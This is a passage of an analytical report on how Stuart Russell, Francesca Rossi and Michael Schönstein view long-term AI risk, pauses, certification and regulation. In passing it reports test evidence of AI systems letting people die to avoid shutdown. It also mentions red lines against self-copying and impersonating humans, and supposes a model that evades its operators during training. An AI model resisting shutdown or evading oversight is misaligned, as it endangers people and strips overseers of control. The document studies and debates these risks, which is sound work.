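Russell thinks companies cannot solve the problem themselves because they are in a race. At the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, he called on governments to pull the brakes (Forster, 2026, *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). He believes the head of every leading AI company would like to "disarm" but that investors would replace anyone who did so alone. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him as saying that governments are failing in their duty if they let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

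At a session on safety coordination during the same summit, he separated the technical task of building safe systems from the political task of preventing anyone from building unsafe ones. The political task needs international action because the harms cross borders, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, spoke at the same session and named shared incident reporting as the most important safety infrastructure to build now. Incident reports help governments learn from past harms and near misses, whereas Russell wants proof of safety first.

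Russell mainly proposes that developers be required to prove a system safe before they may sell it. In October 2026 he called for compulsory state certification and compared AI to passenger aircraft, which may not fly without long testing and a safety certificate. AI is harder to certify because it has so many uses, so he also proposes "behavioural red lines", things that a system must never do. His examples are copying itself without permission, pretending to be human, and advising terrorists on biological weapons. The red lines in the 2024 report restrict what people may use AI for, whereas Russell's also cover what a system might do unprompted. Proving that a model will never copy itself is much harder than checking whether it did so in a test.

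Russell wants hardware controls to deal with developers who ignore the rules and with open-weight models already in circulation. Chips would check that software is safe before running it, and nobody could remove this lock after manufacture. He admits this would be a challenge. The lock would not affect chips already in use, and whoever controlled it would have great power, because they would decide which software the world could run.

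Russell's position on a pause is less clear. In the Spiegel interview he reportedly called for a moratorium while researchers develop safeguards. In October, according to InternetUA, he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development and asked for certification instead. His co-chair Rossi also rejects a slowdown, but they want different things. If no current design for superintelligence could pass Russell's test, certification would amount to a pause until a developer had the required proof. If certification applied only to products for sale, however, it would not cover models used only internally, which a company could also lose control of.

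Russell has signed at least two open letters on extreme risks from AI. Whitworth lists him among the 800 signatories of an October 2025 letter against developing superintelligence before it can be made safe. Russell told Handelsblatt that the letter was meant to demand that developers wait until they can satisfy scientists that superintelligence is safe and the public broadly accepts it, not to call for a ban. He also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to an interview by Heil in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed that statement but not the 2025 letter.

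Waiting would delay any benefits AGI might bring, but Russell argues that many of the promised benefits don't need AGI. He points to the specialised models that predict protein shapes, work that won a Nobel Prize in 2024. He also rejects the argument that regulation would let China win, because China already makes developers submit their systems for government testing.

### A critic's case

Sarah Spiekermann, who researches business computing in Vienna, expects some consequences of AI to be "apocalyptic" but doesn't believe machines will soon wipe out humanity. In Profil's *… dann sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), she objects that none of the prominent people who warn about superintelligence has explained what in their data suggests it is coming. She says she might be less sceptical if one of them had.

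This is a fair demand, and Russell meets only part of it. His argument is about what would happen if people built machines more capable than themselves without solving the problem of control, so no data on timing could refute it. The case for urgent regulation needs more evidence, because governments have to weigh this danger against others, and for it Russell has offered a gut feeling, a list of missing breakthroughs and other people's estimates. He did testify that there is qualitative evidence of AI systems letting people die to avoid shutdown. Such behaviour in a test supports his claim that machines may resist shutdown, but it is little evidence of how soon they could succeed.

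Other critics suspect the motives behind the warnings. The writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story the industry itself has imposed. In ERR's *Dan Bogdanov* (2026), the Estonian security researcher dismisses talk of runaway AI as a smokescreen for more ordinary cyber and economic risks. The charge of salesmanship fits Russell poorly, because he is a university professor who wants to stop companies from selling unsafe products. But it does weaken one of his favourite pieces of evidence, company executives' high estimates of extinction risk, because the executives may gain from making their technology sound powerful.

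Russell answers that the concern extends well beyond executives. In August 2026 he wrote in the Guardian about an open letter from 1,367 researchers and engineers, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to AInauten News' *Experts are warning* (2026), he used it to argue that fear of an AI catastrophe is not a fringe position. The letter is good evidence that many people who build these systems are worried, but counting signatures doesn't answer Spiekermann's question about the data.

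## What do Francesca Rossi and Michael Schönstein say about long-term AI risk?

Rossi says that no country wants AI systems that escape human control, but in public she talks more about harms that AI already causes. In 2023 she argued that a pause in AI development would be a mistake, and by November 2026 she was calling a slowdown impossible. Schönstein has said very little publicly about his own views on long-term risk.

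### What Rossi said in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and US President Donald Trump replied that slowing down would favour China. Galli (2026) asked whether such appeals had more to do with safety or marketing in *Tra sicurezza e marketing, cosa c'è dietro gli appelli al rallentamento*. In October, Rossi gave her view to the Italian magazine Formiche in Covato's *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA* (2026).

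Covato asked her which of the risks people expect from AI are already here but underrated. She named four:

- Discrimination: systems that learn from data can reproduce and amplify inequality in hiring, credit and healthcare, often in ways that are hard to detect.
- Loss of trust: beyond disinformation itself, people may stop believing that they can establish what is true.
- Over-reliance: people who lean on machines too much may slowly lose their ability to judge, learn and decide. She thought this might be the most underrated risk.
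- An unprepared workforce: people talk a lot about how many jobs AI will change and much less about training workers and redesigning their roles.

Rossi does not list extinction, but Covato had asked about present risks, so we can infer little from its absence about what she thinks of it. Over-reliance is also a long-term risk, even though it has no single catastrophic moment. People who get used to accepting a machine's decisions will be worse at noticing when it goes wrong, which weakens human oversight. Rossi did not make that connection in her answer.

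When Covato asked whether rivalry between the United States and China would prevent common rules, Rossi said the rivalry made dialogue difficult but not impossible, because no country wants systems that escape control, enable large cyberattacks or destabilise the information environment. She saw the most room for agreement on technical matters, such as international standards, testing methods and the exchange of safety practices, and mentioned the OECD and the United Nations as places for this work. In her view, technical standards often survive political disputes because they meet practical needs on both sides.

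Rossi was blunter on 26 November, at an event held by the news agency Adnkronos. "Stopping or slowing a global process is impossible," she said in Italian, according to Pulcini's *Rossi (Ibm): "Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile"* (2026). She explained that some might agree to slow down and others would not. In Zazoom's copy of the agency's text, *Rossi Ibm* (2026), she also objects that people who want to slow the development of new capabilities treat it as separate from the development of governance, which she would build into the development process.

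### Her position since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems. Russell signed it. Two months later Rossi and her IBM colleague Christina Montgomery replied on the World Economic Forum's website with *How to keep AI development moving without compromising safety and security* (Montgomery and Rossi, 2023). They granted that the letter's intentions were good but objected that "these systems are within our control today, as are the solutions". They argued that responsible training is one way developers improve a system. They also expected a blanket pause to cause more harm, at a time when companies already seemed to be investing less in AI ethics.

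This was a weak reply to the letter's main worry, which was about systems more powerful than those of 2023. Being able to control today's systems does not guarantee that we can control their successors. Montgomery and Rossi made a stronger point when they insisted that attention to future systems should not crowd out work on current ones. They asked for "precision regulation", with the strictest rules for the uses of AI that could do society the most harm.

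Rossi was also the first signatory of a letter by 19 current, former and incoming presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that she led from 2022 to 2025. The letter is undated but comes from about the same period. It offers "a balanced perspective" on AI, lists errors, bias, threats to privacy, misuse and effects on jobs among the concerns, and encourages research on both short-term and longer-term effects, but does not mention a pause. Rossi's article with Montgomery is evidence that she opposed a pause, but her signature on the AAAI letter is not, because Bart Selman, a former AAAI president, signed both that letter and the one calling for a pause.

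Rossi set out her approach to regulation in most detail on 3 October 2023, when she testified to the Italian parliament. In *Come supportare un approccio responsabile all'Intelligenza Artificiale*, Rossi (2023) argued that the law should attach risk to applications of AI instead of to the technology itself. She gave the example of bias, which developers cannot properly find and correct in a foundation model (a general model on which others build) because nobody yet knows what the finished product will be for. They can do so in a more specific model, once its purpose and setting are clear.

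The example works for bias but not for every danger. If a foundation model can help someone make a biological weapon, it has that ability before anyone chooses an application for it. A model could also resist correction while its developer is still testing it. Rossi's scheme could cover part of this problem, because she wanted rules for everyone in the supply chain, including those who train and test foundation models. But a regulator who measures risk by application would have little reason to examine a model closely before it has an application.

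Rossi testified that aligning AI with human values was an open problem that researchers take seriously. She suggested that combining machine learning with logic and explicit knowledge might help, and warned that malicious or ill-informed users could cause dangerous behaviour. She did not mention extinction or loss of control. In response to the criticism that consulting everyone affected by AI slows technology down, she said it might look that way but was a faster route to the real goal, human progress. So she was already willing to accept some delay if it served a purpose.

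World AI Cannes lists Francesca Rossi as a speaker in a 2024 debate titled "Should we slow down research on AI?", but there seems to be no public record of what she said there.

### The AAAI panel and its survey

As AAAI president, Rossi picked 24 experienced researchers to study where the field was heading. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and AAAI (2025) published the resulting report, covering 17 topics, in March 2025. In her introduction, Rossi wrote that researchers increasingly study behaviour that emerges in AI systems instead of properties that someone designed and checked, so careful testing matters more than ever. She also warned that fierce competition between companies and countries might hurt efforts at global governance.

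Russell was on the panel and chaired the chapter on ethics and safety with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The chapter includes the King Midas argument about badly specified objectives and calls current methods of alignment "extremely brittle". It also rejects the usual division between "ethics" researchers, who supposedly care about present harms, and "safety" researchers, who supposedly care about extinction. Its reasoning is that AI can be unsafe today, and that building something with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be unethical. Rossi included Russell's fears in a report to the whole field, but AAAI presents the findings as the opinions of the panel's members, so the chapter does not show that she shares them.

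The accompanying survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Their priorities on ethics were close to Rossi's, with 75% counting misinformation among the most pressing challenges and about 59% counting privacy.

The best-known question was how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches", which means using more data and computing power, would lead to AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Russell told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed "misplaced" to him, according to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute*.

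Respondents could skip topics, so the 76% result on AGI may rest on far fewer than 475 answers. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. News reports such as Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* nevertheless applied the 76% to all 475 people. The sample also came from one scientific society and probably included few people from the handful of companies that build the largest models.

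AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the 76% could still prove right. The AAAI question was about a method and had no date, and it is not obvious whether the training techniques companies have added since early 2025 count as scaling up the old approach.

The result isn't a good reason to think that powerful AI is far away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI. They also change their minds quickly. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2060, but those surveyed in 2023 saw an even chance by 2047.

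According to The Decoder, 70% of the survey's respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, although 82% wanted AGI under public control if private companies developed it. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority slightly differently, as people who either did not support a halt or believed nobody could enforce one. These are different objections, since someone who thinks a halt is unenforceable might welcome one that could be enforced.

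### Is a slowdown impossible?

Rossi's statement at the Adnkronos event covers both stopping AI development and slowing it, but stopping is much harder because a worldwide stop needs almost everyone to comply. Slowing the most advanced work only requires the few developers doing it to hold back, at least for a while. If their nearest rival were nine months behind, they could spend several extra months on safety tests and still be ahead. After that, they would need the rival to cooperate, and Rossi's point that some will refuse would be much stronger.

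The best reply is that rivals do not need to trust each other if they can check what the other side is doing. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. For AI, the nearest equivalent is computing power, since training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. The Future of Life Institute's letter quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models, and said that point had come.

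AI would be harder to limit than missiles because the same chips serve many harmless purposes and developers keep finding ways to get more out of them. Some development would therefore get around a limit, but the limit could still slow development overall, which is all that most of its supporters need.

The politics are a bigger obstacle. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and an agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading companies. Public opinion is less hostile. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 US adults, 64% wanted work on superhuman AI suspended until it is proven safe or banned outright. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its poll is not neutral evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, according to a Bloomberg report listed by Zazoom, and later that month it scrapped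 a model that had failed its safety tests. These steps by one company fall far short of a global agreement. Still, "impossible" is too strong a word for a political forecast, and Rossi's own view that no country wants to lose control of AI is a reason to think that forecast could change.

### Would it be a bad idea?

She also objects that a slowdown separates capabilities from governance. This is a fair criticism of a pause with no plan for using the time. But people who want a slowdown usually want to let safety research and regulation catch up, and Montgomery and Rossi themselves described the 2023 proposal as a way to make time for new ethics standards.

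Building governance into development could also lead to a slowdown. If a company tests a model halfway through training and finds that it evades its operators, having to stop and fix the problem would slow development. The test would have no governing effect if the company could carry on regardless. Rossi has not said publicly whether she would want the company to stop in such a case, so it is unclear how far her position is from that of people who ask for a slowdown. The standards she hopes rival countries will share could help both sides measure whether a system is safe, but they would not by themselves oblige anyone to stop either.

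In the Formiche interview, Rossi argued that safety and competitiveness do not conflict, because the lasting advantage will go to whoever builds trustworthy systems rather than whoever has the most powerful models. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as unreliable answers or biased decisions. It is less convincing for loss of control, because buyers cannot easily tell whether a model that works well today will lead to later models that people can no longer correct, so the market may not reward developers for preventing this.

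IBM has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells software that helps companies comply with AI rules (*Conformità normativa dell'AI*, 2025), but Rossi's arguments should be judged on their merits.

### Schönstein's thin record

Far less is available on Schönstein, at least in English, and it is mainly short biographies and conference listings. According to his OECD biography, he coordinated the labour ministry's work on digital change, including its part in Germany's AI strategy. Falling Walls, a Berlin science organisation, lists him as a speaker in 2024. None of this material includes his opinion on extinction, loss of control or the timing of AGI. His career in strategic foresight has involved planning for uncertain futures, but that doesn't show which ones he considers likely. The German government's positions and the expert group's scores can't be taken as his own views,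 because he may disagree with either.
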